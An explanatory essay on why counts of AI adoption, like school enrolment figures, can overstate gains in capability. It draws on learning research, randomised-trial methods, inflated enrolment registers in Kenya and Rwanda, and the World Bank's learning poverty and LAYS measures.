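# Counting AI adoption and measuring what people can do: lessons from school enrolment and learning

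## What would it mean for AI to make people more capable?

AI adoption is the spread of AI tools, such as the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, among people and organisations. Governments and companies mostly track it with adoption metrics, which measure the number or share of people who have, open or use a tool, or how much they use it. Commentators often treat a rising count as a sign that people are becoming more capable. Many governments once treated school enrolment the same way, until tests showed that many enrolled children could not read. Similarly, a person with an AI account may not be gaining skill. Adoption metrics therefore leave open whether using AI makes people more competent, and how anyone could tell.

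### Access, use, help and skill

When an employer buys an AI assistant for the whole office, a trainee accountant there has access once her login arrives. She becomes a user when she opens the assistant and pastes in a set of accounts. If she then finishes the accounts faster or with fewer mistakes, she is doing better while she uses it. She has become more capable if, when the assistant is down, she still does the work better than she would have if the office had never bought it. People often confuse access, use, better performance with the assistant and greater capability, but any of the first three can happen without the next.

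In *Person-plus*, the psychologist Perkins (1993) rejected the belief that people will more or less automatically make good use of any support within reach. He called this belief the "fingertip effect". People may also use a tool and get no help from it, if the tool is bad at the task or they ask it for the wrong thing.

Doing better with help and becoming able to do more afterwards look the same on the day, so the difference between them is harder to see. Psychologists of learning treat this distinction as basic. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines performance as what a teacher can observe during practice or just after it, which fluctuates, and learning as the relatively permanent change that supports retention and use in new settings. Its example of learning without performance is a newcomer to a city who rides the bus to work every day and gradually learns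 the route, though nobody would find out until the newcomer has to drive. Conversely, a driver might follow a navigation app across the city for a month and arrive on time every morning without learning the route, then get lost when the phone dies.

A finished worksheet was already weak evidence of what a pupil knew, and it is weaker still when software can do the whole exercise. *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026) points out that a teacher may then need to set a separate task to find out what the pupil learned. AI companies have the same problem with far more people. Their logs contain the tasks users bring and the output they receive, but Fan (2026) argues in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that such logs don't capture whether users become better at doing those tasks on their own.

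### Assisted gain and retained gain

We can distinguish the last two steps with two subtractions, each comparing a group that had AI with a control group of similar people who did not.

**Assisted gain** = the AI group's score while using AI − the control group's score on the same task

**Retained gain** = the AI group's later score without AI − the control group's score without AI on the same test

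Suppose a college runs an evening course in bookkeeping for 300 adults. It teaches 100 of them with no AI. It gives another 100 an AI assistant called Maple and the last 100 a rival assistant called Birch. Everyone in the Maple and Birch groups opens the assistant every week, so the college can truthfully report 200 active users. It marks everything out of 100, and these are the average scores:

| | No AI | Maple | Birch |
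|---|---|---|---|
| Test before the course, nobody has AI | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Exercise during the course, Maple and Birch switched on | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| Test one month after the course, nobody has AI | 55 | 63 | 49 |
| Assisted gain | | +20 | +20 |
| Retained gain | | +8 | −6 |

Maple and Birch have the same adoption figures and assisted scores. A month later, Maple's learners score 8 points higher than people who never had AI, and Birch's score 6 points lower. If the college pooled its 200 users, it would find an average retained gain of 1 point and might conclude that AI makes no difference to anyone.

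Birch's learners improved at bookkeeping, from 45 to 49, and the college would have seen only that improvement if it had tested them alone, before and after. Their retained gain is negative because they learned less than they would have without Birch. The people with no AI went from 45 to 55 in the same period. Fan writes the change in a person's unassisted capability as ΔK = K₁ − K₀, the later level minus the starting level. If both groups start at the same average level, the retained gain is the average ΔK of the AI group minus the average ΔK of the control group. This is 18 − 10 = 8 for Maple and 4 − 10 = −6 for Birch.

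These two quantities go by several other names. In *Partners in Cognition*, Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991) distinguished effects "with" a technology, which appear while person and machine work together, from effects "of" it, which remain when the person works without the machine. Researchers who study the dangers of AI tend to use the term "uplift". *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines one version of uplift as the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people alone. This ratio measures assisted performance, so it is 80 ÷ 60, or about 1.33, for both Maple and Birch and cannot distinguish the two. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement. The neutral term is "treatment effect", which can be positive, negative or zero.

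### How a trial produces these numbers

Subtracting one group's scores from another's is informative only if the groups were alike to begin with. If the college had let people choose, the keenest learners might have signed up for Maple, or the struggling ones might have. Either way, a later difference in scores could reflect who signed up rather than what Maple did. Evaluators call this selection bias, and it can make a tool look better or worse than it is. Comparisons of AI users and non-users in ordinary life routinely have this problem.

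Ideally, a researcher would teach 100 people with Maple, then go back in time and teach the same people without it. Their outcome without Maple is the counterfactual, which can't be observed. A randomised trial estimates it using a control group chosen by lottery. *Introduction to randomized evaluations*, from J-PAL, a research network that tests social programmes, explains that a coin flip or similar device determines who gets the programme and who goes into the control, or comparison, group. The groups therefore differ only by chance at the start, and those differences shrink as the groups grow.

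Chance differences between the groups don't vanish, though. In the bookkeeping example, suppose individual scores typically fall about 20 points either side of the average. With 100 people in each group, luck would commonly put the two averages about 3 points apart, so a gain of 8 is fairly convincing. With 20 people in each group, the gap from luck would commonly be about 6 points, so a gain of 8 could easily be due to luck. This is why a small trial that finds no difference is poor evidence that there is none.

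What the control group does during the trial matters as much as its size. The college's no-AI learners had a textbook and a weekly class. If they had a human tutor instead and scored 70 a month later, Maple's 63 would be a retained gain of −7, even though Maple's learners would know just as much as before. Comparing AI with ordinary study therefore answers a different question from comparing it with good teaching.

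Researchers often report the gap between groups as an effect size in standard deviations (SD). The standard deviation is a measure of how spread out individual scores are, and dividing by it puts tests with different marking schemes on one scale:

**Effect size** = (AI group's average − control group's average) ÷ standard deviation of scores

With a standard deviation (SD) of 20, the assisted gain in the example is 20 ÷ 20 = 1.0 SD for both tools, and the retained gains are +0.4 SD for Maple and −0.3 SD for Birch. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.4 SD puts the average Maple learner ahead of about 66 percent of the no-AI group, compared with 50 percent if there were no gain.

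Maple's effect of 0.4 SD would be smallish by the usual rule of thumb, from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, which counts 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. Cohen took those cut-offs from social psychology experiments, mostly on American students. Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, argued that they are wrong for education, where programmes seldom do so well. The Center for Global Development, a research institute, summarises Kraft's alternative: the median effect in randomised trials of education programmes in high-income countries was 0.10 SD, and anything above 0.20 counts as large. By that standard, Maple would be a very good programme.

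A weakness of this unit is that it depends on who sat the test. If the college had admitted only experienced clerks, whose scores bunch together with a standard deviation of 10, the same 8 points would be 0.8 SD. The Center for Global Development advises readers to start by asking "a standard deviation of what?" This is good advice for AI trials too, many of which use tests the researchers wrote themselves.

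### People who never use the tool

In the example everybody used the assistant, but in practice people ignore much of what institutions give them. Take-up is the share of people offered a tool who use it, or who use it as much as intended. Suppose the college offers Maple to 100 new learners and only half open it. The 50 users gain 8 points each and the 50 non-users gain nothing, so the 100 learners end up an average of 4 points ahead of the control group. This 4-point difference is the intention-to-treat effect, the average effect of being offered the tool, including on people who never used it.

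Including people in the Maple group who didn't use it dilutes the measured effect, but dropping them would bring back selection bias. Learners who stick with an assistant are probably not typical, and nobody knows which members of the control group would have stuck with it. An employer deciding whether to buy licences for everyone also needs the diluted figure, because some of its staff won't use the assistant either.

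J-PAL's teaching case *Rural Sanitation in Indonesia* shows how to estimate the effect on actual users by dividing the intention-to-treat effect by the difference in take-up between the two groups. For the college, that is 4 ÷ (0.5 − 0) = 8 points. The control group's take-up matters because people outside a programme often get access to it anyway. In the Indonesian trial, 66 percent of the villages assigned to a sanitation programme received it, but so did 13.8 percent of the control villages. This problem could be far worse with AI, since anyone in a control group with a phone can open a chatbot. If 10 of the college's 100 control learners used Maple, the measured effect would fall from 4 points to 3.2, and dividing by 0.5 − 0.1 would again give 8. This calculation assumes that the offer itself has no effect on people who don't use the tool.

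### Testing later, and testing something new

A test taken right after practice picks up a good deal that people will forget within days. A delayed test is an unaided test that people take days, weeks or months after learning, and a "retained gain" is a gain measured on such a test. But some people drop out before the delayed test, and if weaker learners leave one group faster than the other, the groups are no longer comparable, even though a lottery assigned people to them.

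*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture or gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students were randomly assigned to work with or without AI. They all then took a short knowledge test without AI, and about a week later they took another test and wrote another essay on the same topic, again without AI. For students who had AI, the first essay measures assisted performance and the first test measures what they could do unaided right afterwards, but only the second session can show what they retained.

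Even a delayed test can be too easy if it repeats the practice questions. Transfer is success on problems that differ from the ones people practised. A bookkeeping student who can still balance the ledger from week three has retained something, but transfer would mean balancing books laid out in a way the course never covered. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), which deals with people who use AI to check claims, sets a demanding standard for transfer. People must be able to accept, reject or suspend judgement on new claims, on topics they never practised, months later and without an assistant. One such claim might be that a sports drink helps people who rarely exercise, when the only evidence is a trial on trained athletes. Judging it is harder than remembering a rule about evidence after being told that the rule applies, because the learner has to notice that it does.

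### Three meanings of "capable"

The retained gain measures unaided performance, meaning how well a person does a task without AI. This is one definition of "capable", and many thoughtful people would say it is the wrong one.

Perkins wrote about a student with a careful notebook on medieval history. Most theories of learning count only what is in the student's head, a view of the learner that Perkins called the "person-solo". Perkins contrasted this with the "person-plus", the student together with the notebook, who can answer many more questions. Similarly, an engineer designing a bridge uses tables, formulas and drawing software, and isn't expected to work from memory. On this view, we should measure what the person and the tool produce together. By that measure, Birch and Maple each added 20 points, and Birch will keep adding them for as long as its users have it.

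A third meaning is skill with AI, which is the ability to get good results from it, including choosing when to use it and catching its errors. Like unaided skill, it belongs to the person, but it appears only when they have the tool. It also differs from the joint result. If the company behind Birch releases a better model, Birch users' scores may rise although none of them has learned anything. The table has no measure of skill with AI. To get one, the college would have to give all its learners the same assistant and compare their results.

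Two people can agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether Birch made its users more capable or held them back, because they disagree about which row matters. We return to that disagreement after presenting the evidence on each row, when it will be easier to discuss.

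## How did school enrolment come to overstate learning?

School enrolment is the number of pupils on school registers, often given as a share of all school-age children. Since 1990, governments and aid agencies have relied heavily on it as evidence that education in poorer countries is improving. Enrolment has risen a great deal, and most of the rise is real. But it overstated learning, both because some registers grew faster than the number of children in class and because many children who did attend never learned to read.

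### How enrolment became the headline figure

UNESCO's *Global Education Monitoring Report* (2026) lists three sets of global education goals that governments have agreed on since 1990: access to primary school for every child (1990), completion of primary school (2000) and completion of secondary school (2015). The 2000 goal became one of the Millennium Development Goals, the United Nations' targets for 2015. Although the goal was completion, officials tracked it largely with the net enrolment ratio, the share of primary-age children enrolled in primary school. Hewett and Lloyd (2005), in *Progress Toward Education for All*, reviewed the two indicators in common use at the time, this ratio and the share of pupils who reach grade five. Officials could calculate both without finding out what any child knew.

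Ending school fees seemed to be the quickest way to raise enrolment. Malawi, Uganda, Ethiopia and Tanzania ended primary school fees, and Kenya followed in January 2003. Fees had kept children out of school. KCUR (2012), an American public radio station, interviewed Agnes Munuhe, a Kenyan teachers' adviser whose parents could not always pay, and who did not learn to read until she was 16. KCUR also reported that enrolment in Kenya's public schools rose from 6.1 million in 2002 to 7.4 million in 2004.

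UNESCO counts 1.4 billion pupils in primary and secondary school worldwide in 2024, 327 million (30 percent) more than in 2000. Over the same period, the share of children completing primary school rose from 77 to 88 percent, and the share completing upper secondary from 37 to 61 percent. Another 273 million children and young people are still out of school.

The goals required faster growth than this. Clemens (2004), an economist at the Center for Global Development, called them "utopian" because enrolment depends more on family incomes and parents' education, which change slowly, than on education policy. UNESCO now accepts that the goals became more ambitious faster than school systems could expand. Governments therefore had a strong reason to want the enrolment figure to rise, whether or not they could build schools fast enough.

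### Registers that grew faster than classrooms

Before 2003, Kenyan primary schools raised money from parents for desks, books and repairs. The government then banned this and sent each school a grant twice a year instead, as Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues explain in *Why Did Abolishing Fees Not Increase Public School Enrollment in Kenya?* (2013). According to the Center for Global Development's *Seeing Like a State in Africa* (2013), a school that reports more pupils gets more money and more teachers, so its head teacher has a reason to exaggerate. Parents answering a household survey have no such reason, so comparing their answers with schools' records can reveal exaggeration.

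Sandefur and Glassman (2014), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, compared official enrolment rates with rates from 46 household surveys in 21 African countries. Fourteen of the countries had at least two surveys, which allowed 21 comparisons of growth. Official rates rose by an average of 12.9 percentage points between surveys and household survey rates by 9.8, so official figures overstated growth by 3.1 points, or about a third. Sandefur and Glassman found no such bias outside Africa.

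That average depends heavily on two cases. The official figures overstated growth by 21.4 points in Kenya between 1998 and 2003 and by 15 points in Rwanda between 2005 and 2010. Without those two, the average gap falls to about 1.5 points, and in 6 of the 21 comparisons the official figures grew more slowly than the survey figures. Kenya and Rwanda had both recently switched from fees to grants per pupil. Across the whole sample, the Center for Global Development's *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong* puts the gap between official and survey figures at 2.4 points before countries abolished fees, and finds that it grew by roughly 10 points afterwards. With so few comparisons, that estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with an increase of anywhere from about 3 to 18 points.

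The Kenyan figures are odder than a simple story of invented pupils would suggest:

| Kenya, net primary enrolment (%) | 1998 | 2003 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Education records | 56.4 | 74.2 | 82.0 |
| Household survey | 82.3 | 78.7 | 78.7 |

Between 1998 and 2008, the ministry's enrolment rate rose by 26 points, while the rate in the survey of parents fell slightly. The ministry's rate started far below the survey's and ended slightly above it. Some of the children added to the ministry's count may have been in school all along but not previously reported.

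Using different household surveys, Bold and colleagues found that 71.2 percent of primary-age children were in government primary schools in 1997 and 71.6 percent in 2006. The share in private schools rose from 3.8 to 8.9 percent, so somewhat more children were in school overall. Although the government share barely changed, many pupils entered and left government schools. Children of parents with little schooling came in, while families headed by someone with higher education left, and the percentage of these families' children in government schools fell from 63 to 47.

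Vaccination data help test whether the grants caused the gap. From 2000 the vaccine fund GAVI paid governments $20 for each additional child officially reported to have received the DTP3 vaccine, but made no such payment for measles vaccination. Sandefur and Glassman found that the excess of official figures over survey figures then grew faster for DTP3 than for measles. The same health ministries reported both, so general sloppiness can't easily explain the difference.

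Kenya's records still have this problem. In late 2025 its education ministry compared the national register with schools' own counts. Wanjala and Kiplimo (2026), in *School heads, county officials face probe and suspension*, reported that the register listed 5,833,175 primary pupils but officials could verify only 4,947,271. The headline put the number of "ghost students" at 800,000. However, junior schools had 543,250 more pupils than the register listed, and across all levels the overstatement was about 430,000 pupils, or 3.7 percent. Some of the missing primary pupils may have been on the wrong list, since primary and junior schools share compounds. Nyaundi (2026), in *Ghost schools scandal*, adds more ordinary causes, such as schools that never recorded transfers and dropouts. Even so, inaccurate secondary school figures cost taxpayers 912 million shillings in a single term, according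 to the newspaper Nation.

### Children who were in class and did not learn

Accurate registers would not have solved the larger problem, which is that children can be enrolled in school and learn little. Researchers describe this problem with a learning profile, which Kaffenberger (2019) defines as the average level and spread of a skill among a group of children as they move up through the grades. The slope of the profile shows how much each extra year of school adds. Enrolment is a fair guide to learning when the slope is steep, but when it is flat, a country can fill its schools while children learn very little.

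Countries differ widely in how much pupils learn from the same number of years in school. Across more than 50 countries, only half of adults who had finished primary school and gone no further could read. Kaffenberger and Pritchett (2020) report that in Nigeria only 10 percent of women who had completed six years of school could read a simple sentence, while in Rwanda more than 90 percent could. Yet Rwanda's enrolment registers were among the most inflated in Sandefur and Glassman's comparison, so the accuracy of a country's enrolment figures is not a reliable guide to whether its pupils learn to read.

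Pritchett and Sandefur (2017), in *Girls' Schooling and Women's Literacy*, calculated what would happen if every girl completed grade six and learned as much per grade as girls already did in her country. The share of women who cannot read would fall from 82 to 25 percent in Ethiopia but only from 58 to 53 percent in Nigeria, even though both countries would have met the same enrolment target.

These figures come from adults who left school years earlier. Some may have forgotten how to read, and those who stopped after primary school were probably weaker pupils than those who went on. Testing children directly avoids both problems. The best-known tests of this kind are the Annual Status of Education Report (ASER), which the Indian charity Pratham has run since 2005, and Uwezo, which adapted the method for Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda. Volunteers visit homes and ask each child to read a few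 letters, some words and a short text, and to do simple sums. Home visits reach children who are absent from school or not enrolled, and schools cannot prepare their pupils for them.

In rural India, ASER has found year after year that more than 95 percent of children aged 6 to 14 are enrolled in school, but only about half of those in grade 5 can read a grade 2 text. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2018* reports that three-quarters of grade 3 pupils tested in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda did not understand a sentence such as "The name of the dog is Puppy" when asked to read it.

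The RISE Programme (2021), a research project on school systems, found that more than half of children had basic literacy by the end of grade 3 in only 4 of 18 countries. Its standard was strict, since a child who got one maths question wrong failed the numeracy test, so a lower threshold would produce higher figures. Worldwide, 58 percent of children could read at the minimum expected level at the end of primary school in 2019, according to the United Nations' *Quality education* page.

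As schools filled up, the share of people who could read after completing five years of school hardly changed in most countries, and it fell in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Le Nestour, Moscoviz and Sandefur (2022) found this in *The Long-Run Decline of Education Quality in the Developing World*, which compared men and women born between 1950 and 2000 in 87 countries. They used surveys in which interviewers hand adults a card and ask them to read a sentence aloud.

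The researchers' first version also showed a steep drop for India. The economist Jean Drèze thought it looked suspicious, and a new survey round showed he was right to worry. According to the Center for Global Development, the researchers dropped an older survey that seemed to have measured literacy differently, and India's decline became much gentler. In both versions, under 40 percent of young Indian adults with five years of school can read. Measures of learning can also be wrong, but this error came to light because people had been tested more than once.

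### Why a year of school could add so little

One cause is that lessons move on whether or not pupils have kept up. A child who can't read by the end of grade 2 goes on to grade 3 lessons that assume reading, gets little from them, and is further behind in grade 4. In 2012 Pritchett and Amanda Beatty built a simple model in which children learn only from lessons close to their current level. When they simulated two countries whose children had the same potential, children in the country with the faster curriculum learned much less. The simulation doesn't show how much of the real shortfall comes from this, but it does produce the small learning gains per year of school that researchers observe.

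Teachers are often missing as well. *Enrollment without Learning* (2017) describes a research programme that used unannounced visits, classroom observation and tests of teachers in seven African countries. According to the *World Development Report 2018*, surprise visits in seven African countries found one teacher in five absent from school and another fifth at school but not in their classrooms. Enrolment figures count pupils whether or not a teacher is in the room.

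These failures could continue for years because few people were measuring their results. Le Nestour and colleagues note that standardised tests are costly and infrequent, and that very few poorer countries take part in internationally comparable ones. Enrolment is still better measured than learning. UNESCO is reviewing progress on the 2015 goals in three instalments. It began with access, for which it describes the data as abundant, and will cover learning in 2027, for which it describes the data as scarce and harder to interpret. The United Nations' latest review had enrolment figures for 2024 but nothing more recent than 2019 for reading worldwide.

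Incentives also favoured enrolment over learning. Kenya's school grants depend only on the number of pupils on the register, not on whether they can read. Politicians have a similar incentive. UNESCO calculates that a child starting preschool today will on average have six education ministers before the last year of secondary school. A minister who abolishes fees can announce the new enrolment figure within a year, but the children who benefit from better reading lessons will finish school under a different minister.

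Long-run literacy data don't support overcrowding after the end of school fees as a general explanation for the decline in quality. Le Nestour and colleagues found that the decline began before most countries abolished fees, and that on average its direction didn't change significantly when they did. Many people nonetheless blame the end of fees, and Eco-Business' *More children out of school for the 7th year in a row* (2026), which carries UNESCO's press release, includes the claim that making school affordable "compromised quality".

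### What enrolment did achieve

The case for enrolment is stronger than the reading scores suggest. Hardly anyone learns to read without going to school. In the surveys that Le Nestour and colleagues used, the median literacy rate among people with no schooling was 2 percent for women and 5 percent for men. Literacy among people with five years of school stagnated, but literacy in the whole population rose substantially because many more people got that much schooling.

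Falling averages can also be a sign of success. Take 100 children, of whom 60 come from better-off families and are already in school. Fees end, the other 40 enrol, and teaching improves a little for everybody:

| | Number of children | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| In school all along | 60 | 50 | 54 |
| Enrolled when fees ended | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Average of enrolled pupils | | 50 | 44.4 |
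| Average of all children | | 34 | 44.4 |

Every child knows more than before, but the average score in the schools has dropped by more than 5 points. Testing children at home, as ASER and Uwezo do, matters because the average can then include all 100 children, enrolled or not.

Something like this happened in Kenya when school fees ended. Lucas and Mbiti (2012) studied the change in *Access, Sorting, and Achievement*, and Bold and colleagues summarise an earlier version of the paper as finding a small fall in public school test scores that seems to come from the change in who attended. It is less clear how much of the long-run stagnation such changes explain. Le Nestour and colleagues used adult height as a rough marker of childhood nutrition and found that later pupils were less select than earlier ones but taller on average, so they may have arrived at school better prepared. Allowing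 for height, or for local growth in enrolment, made the decline smaller but did not remove it. Le Nestour and colleagues call their evidence on this point far from definitive.

Schooling also has benefits that reading tests don't measure. In Ghana, Esther Duflo and colleagues followed teenagers who had won secondary school scholarships by lottery. The winners stayed in school longer and had fewer pregnancies up to age 28. But for primary schooling, much of the benefit seems to depend on learning. *Estimating the impact of women's education on fertility, child mortality, and empowerment* uses surveys from 54 countries and defines a basic education as six years of school plus the ability to read. The estimated effects on family size, children's survival and women's empowerment were 3 to 4 times larger than those from the usual method, which counts only years of school. These are mostly comparisons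 between women who may have differed in other ways, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, they weaken the argument that learning doesn't matter because school has other benefits.

### When a count of participation misleads

The total gain from a programme is the number of people who take part multiplied by how much more they gain, on average, than they would have without it. A count measures only how many take part. If enrolment rises by 30 percent, total learning rises by 30 percent only if the average gain per pupil stays the same. If that average falls by about 23 percent, total learning does not rise.

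The history of enrolment suggests five conditions under which a count misleads. Any one can be enough, and each comes with a check for use on other programmes.

1. **The people who supply the count benefit when it is higher.** Ask participants directly, through a survey run by someone with no stake in the answer, and compare the growth in the two figures. If rewards are distorting the count, the gap should widen after the rewards begin, as it did in Kenya.

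2. **The threshold for being counted is low.** Tighten the definition and see how far the number falls. UNESCO did this for higher education: the share of people aged 25 to 34 with a degree or similar qualification is only about 60 percent of the enrolment rate ten years earlier, largely because many students never graduate.

3. **More participation does not reliably bring more skill.** Draw the equivalent of a learning profile, with the amount of participation on one axis and a test of the skill on the other. A flat line, or lines that differ as much as Nigeria's and Rwanda's, means that the count cannot stand in for skill.

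4. **The kind of person taking part changes as numbers grow.** Early participants may be richer, keener or better prepared than later ones, so their results are a poor guide to everyone else's. Compare similar people over time, and test those who don't take part as well as those who do.

5. **Figures for participation arrive much sooner than figures for results.** Look up the date of the most recent figure of each kind. If participation is up to date and the latest test of skill is years old or doesn't exist, nobody is in a position to notice that the other four conditions hold.

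## How did education researchers learn to measure learning instead of attendance?

Home reading tests such as ASER showed how little many pupils were learning, but ministers and aid agencies still had no measure of learning as simple as the enrolment rate. In 2018 and 2019, researchers at the World Bank and their partners introduced two. Learning poverty is the share of children around age 10 who are out of school or cannot read and understand a simple text. Learning-adjusted years of schooling (LAYS) is the number of years children spend in school, reduced if they learn less than pupils in the best school systems. Both combine participation with test results, but they differ greatly in how they treat a child who attends school and learns nothing.

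### Learning poverty

The World Bank and UNESCO's statistics institute launched learning poverty in October 2019. The World Bank's *Learning Poverty Measure* (2021) gives the formula:

**LP = SD + (1 − SD) × LD**

- **LP** is learning poverty.
- **SD**, or schooling deprivation, is the share of primary-age children who are out of school.
- **LD**, or learning deprivation, is the share of pupils at the end of primary school who read below the minimum proficiency level.

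Since 1 − SD is the share of children in school, the second part of the formula is the share of all children who are in school but can't read. The World Bank assumes that no child outside school can read. This is nearly true of children who have never attended, though some who are out of school at 10 learned to read before they dropped out.

In a hypothetical group of 100 children, 10 are out of school and 45 of the other 90 cannot read. SD is 10 percent and LD is 45 ÷ 90, or 50 percent, so LP is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 55 percent. The table shows three things that might happen next.

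| | Start | The 10 enrol but learn nothing | The 10 enrol and 5 learn to read | Nobody enrols, but 10 more pupils learn to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children in school | 90 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Children who can read | 45 | 45 | 50 | 55 |
| Enrolment | 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Share of pupils who can read | 50% | 45% | 50% | 61% |
| Learning poverty | 55% | 55% | 50% | 45% |

In the second column, every child is now in school, and the share of pupils who can read has dropped from 50 to 45 percent. A minister could announce the first change, and a critic could cite the second as evidence that schools are getting worse. Learning poverty stays at 55 percent because no child's reading has changed. A government therefore can't lower it by filling classrooms without teaching, and doesn't raise it by admitting poor children who have never been to school.

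How much enrolment can reduce learning poverty depends on how good the schools are. In one country, according to a World Bank brief using data from April 2024, 8.8 percent of primary-age children were out of school and 96.6 percent of pupils could not read at the minimum level, so learning poverty was 97 percent. If every out-of-school child enrolled and learned as much as current pupils do, learning poverty would fall by only 0.3 percentage points.

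Errors in school registers can still distort learning poverty, because the World Bank takes the number of children out of school from official enrolment records. Suppose that 10 of the 90 pupils in the example are enrolled on paper but are out of school, and that half of the other 80 can read. True learning poverty is then 60 percent (20 percent out of school plus 40 percent in school but unable to read), not 55 percent. The 10-point error in enrolment causes a 5-point error in learning poverty.

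### Who counts as able to read

In 2019, UNESCO's statistics institute and the Global Alliance to Monitor Learning, which sets standards for comparing tests, published a description of minimum reading proficiency. Pupils who meet it can read short, simple stories and factual texts fluently on their own. They can find information stated outright, explain some of the main ideas and give a simple opinion about the text. Experts then decide which score on each test matches this description.

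A single threshold hides progress below it. A child who starts the year unable to name a letter and ends it reading whole words still counts as learning poor. The World Bank therefore publishes two other measures. The learning deprivation gap is the average distance between the threshold and the scores of pupils below it. Learning deprivation severity also accounts for how unequal those pupils' scores are.

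Suppose the threshold is 100 points. In one class, two struggling readers both score 60. In another, one scores 90 and the other 30. The gap, or average shortfall, is 40 points in both classes. But the child scoring 90 may need only a little practice, while the child scoring 30 probably needs to start again from the alphabet. Economists who measure income poverty often square each shortfall before averaging, which gives more weight to the people furthest behind. Here, that method produces 1,600 for the first class and 2,500 for the second.

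Most countries don't test reading every year, so the World Bank accepts results from up to four years before or after a reference year. For 2015, a result from any year between 2011 and 2019 could count. The World Bank prefers an international reading test, then an international test in another subject, then a national test. Testing programmes choose pupils by grade rather than age, and the World Bank uses results from grades 4 to 6, so some of the "10-year-olds" in the headline figure are older children who started late or repeated a year.

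Many countries have no usable test. The first global estimate of learning poverty used data from 62 countries, home to 80 percent of children in the target age group in low- and middle-income countries. The World Bank's method in effect gives each missing country the average for its region. If countries that don't test have weaker schools than their neighbours, the global estimate is too low. The World Bank's *State of Global Learning Poverty* (2022) identifies sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia as the regions with the largest gaps in data.

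### What lies behind 53, 57 and 70 percent

The World Bank and its partners have published three headline rates for low- and middle-income countries:

| Year | Learning poverty | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 53% | Tests and enrolment records, with regional averages for missing countries |
| 2019 | 57% | The same method, with newer and revised data |
| 2022 | 70% | A simulation of the effects of the pandemic |

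The rates for 2015 and 2019 are estimates based on real tests, but part of the four-point rise between them may reflect different tests rather than worse reading. Before the update, the World Bank had warned that some countries' figures would change significantly because international tests were replacing national ones. In the World Bank's *Turning the tide on global learning poverty* (2022), officials from six organisations claimed only that there had been "no reduction" since 2015, which is the safer conclusion.

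The 70 percent figure comes from a simulation, not from testing children. Schools were fully closed for an average of 141 days between February 2020 and February 2022, and World Bank researchers simulated how much learning children had lost. Rogers (2023), in *State of the Global Education Crisis*, shows that the result rose from 63 percent, in a pessimistic scenario from November 2020, to 67 and then 70 in later simulations. About 3 of the 7 added points come from a higher starting rate before the pandemic, and the other 4 from a larger estimated loss. Evidence from Brazil, India and Mexico confirmed that losses were large, so the direction isn't in much doubt, but the exact figure is uncertain. UNICEF's *70 per cent of 10-year-olds in 'learning poverty'* (2022) nevertheless presented it as a fact in its headline.

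There doesn't appear to be a newer global rate. *Learning Poverty Updates and Revisions* (Cloutier, Geven and colleagues, 2024) describes new figures for 125 countries but no new worldwide one. The World Bank's 57 percent is easily confused with the 58 percent in the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026), which is the share of pupils worldwide who reached the minimum level in 2019. The World Bank's figure is the share of children in low- and middle-income countries, including those out of school, who did not reach it.

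The April 2024 release was the fourth set of revised country figures since 2019. Azevedo, Montoya and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Poverty Updates and Revisions*, explain that some countries' rates changed in an earlier release because new test results had arrived. Frequent revision lets the World Bank replace figures based on weaker tests, but it makes comparing a country's current rate with one from an old report risky. The Bank publishes its code and a note on the changes, so outsiders can check whether a country's rate changed because of children's learning or because of the data.

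### Learning-adjusted years of schooling

Learning poverty covers one skill at one age. Filmer, Rogers and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-Adjusted Years of Schooling (LAYS)*, wanted a replacement for the figure economists normally use for a whole population's education, the average number of years people spend in school. Our World in Data's *Learning-adjusted years of schooling* gives the World Bank's version:

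**LAYS = expected years of schooling × (test score ÷ 625)**

Expected years of schooling is the number of years a child starting school today is likely to attend by age 18. A country would get full credit for each year if its pupils averaged 625, the advanced benchmark on TIMSS, an international maths and science test.

Ghana shows how much the adjustment can matter. A child there can expect about 11.6 years of school, close to the figure in many rich countries. *Does Education Need a QALY and Is LAYS It?*, from the Center for Global Development, estimates that this amounts to around 5.5 learning-adjusted years, which implies a test score of a little under 300. Eswatini had about the same number of learning-adjusted years, although its children spent only 8 years in school, nearly four fewer than children in Ghana.

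*Skills Are Used and Built on the Job* (Stacy, 2026) gives recent averages by income group. The last column shows the share of each year that remains after the adjustment.

| Countries | Expected years | Learning-adjusted years | Share of each year credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 12.2 | 9.5 | 78% |
| Upper-middle income | 11.5 | 7.8 | 68% |
| Lower-middle income | 9.7 | 5.7 | 59% |
| Low income | 7 | 3.7 | 53% |

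LAYS can fall while children spend longer in school. Stacy reports that this happened in 13 of the 37 low- and lower-middle-income countries with comparable data for 2010 and 2025, even though enrolment generally rose. Counting only years of schooling would have shown progress in many of them.

### Putting different tests on one scale

LAYS needs a test score for every country on the same scale, but many poorer countries don't take part in the main international tests. Angrist, Djankov and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring human capital using global learning data*, combined seven testing programmes to produce scores for 164 countries, home to 98 percent of the world's population. They call these harmonised learning outcomes, or harmonised test scores.

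The method depends on countries whose pupils have taken two tests. Suppose pupils in one country averaged 500 on a regional test and 400 on an international one. Pupils in a second country took only the regional test and averaged 450. Multiplying 450 by 400 ÷ 500 gives 360, an estimate of what they would have scored on the international test. This works well if the two tests cover similar skills and the country that took both is typical.

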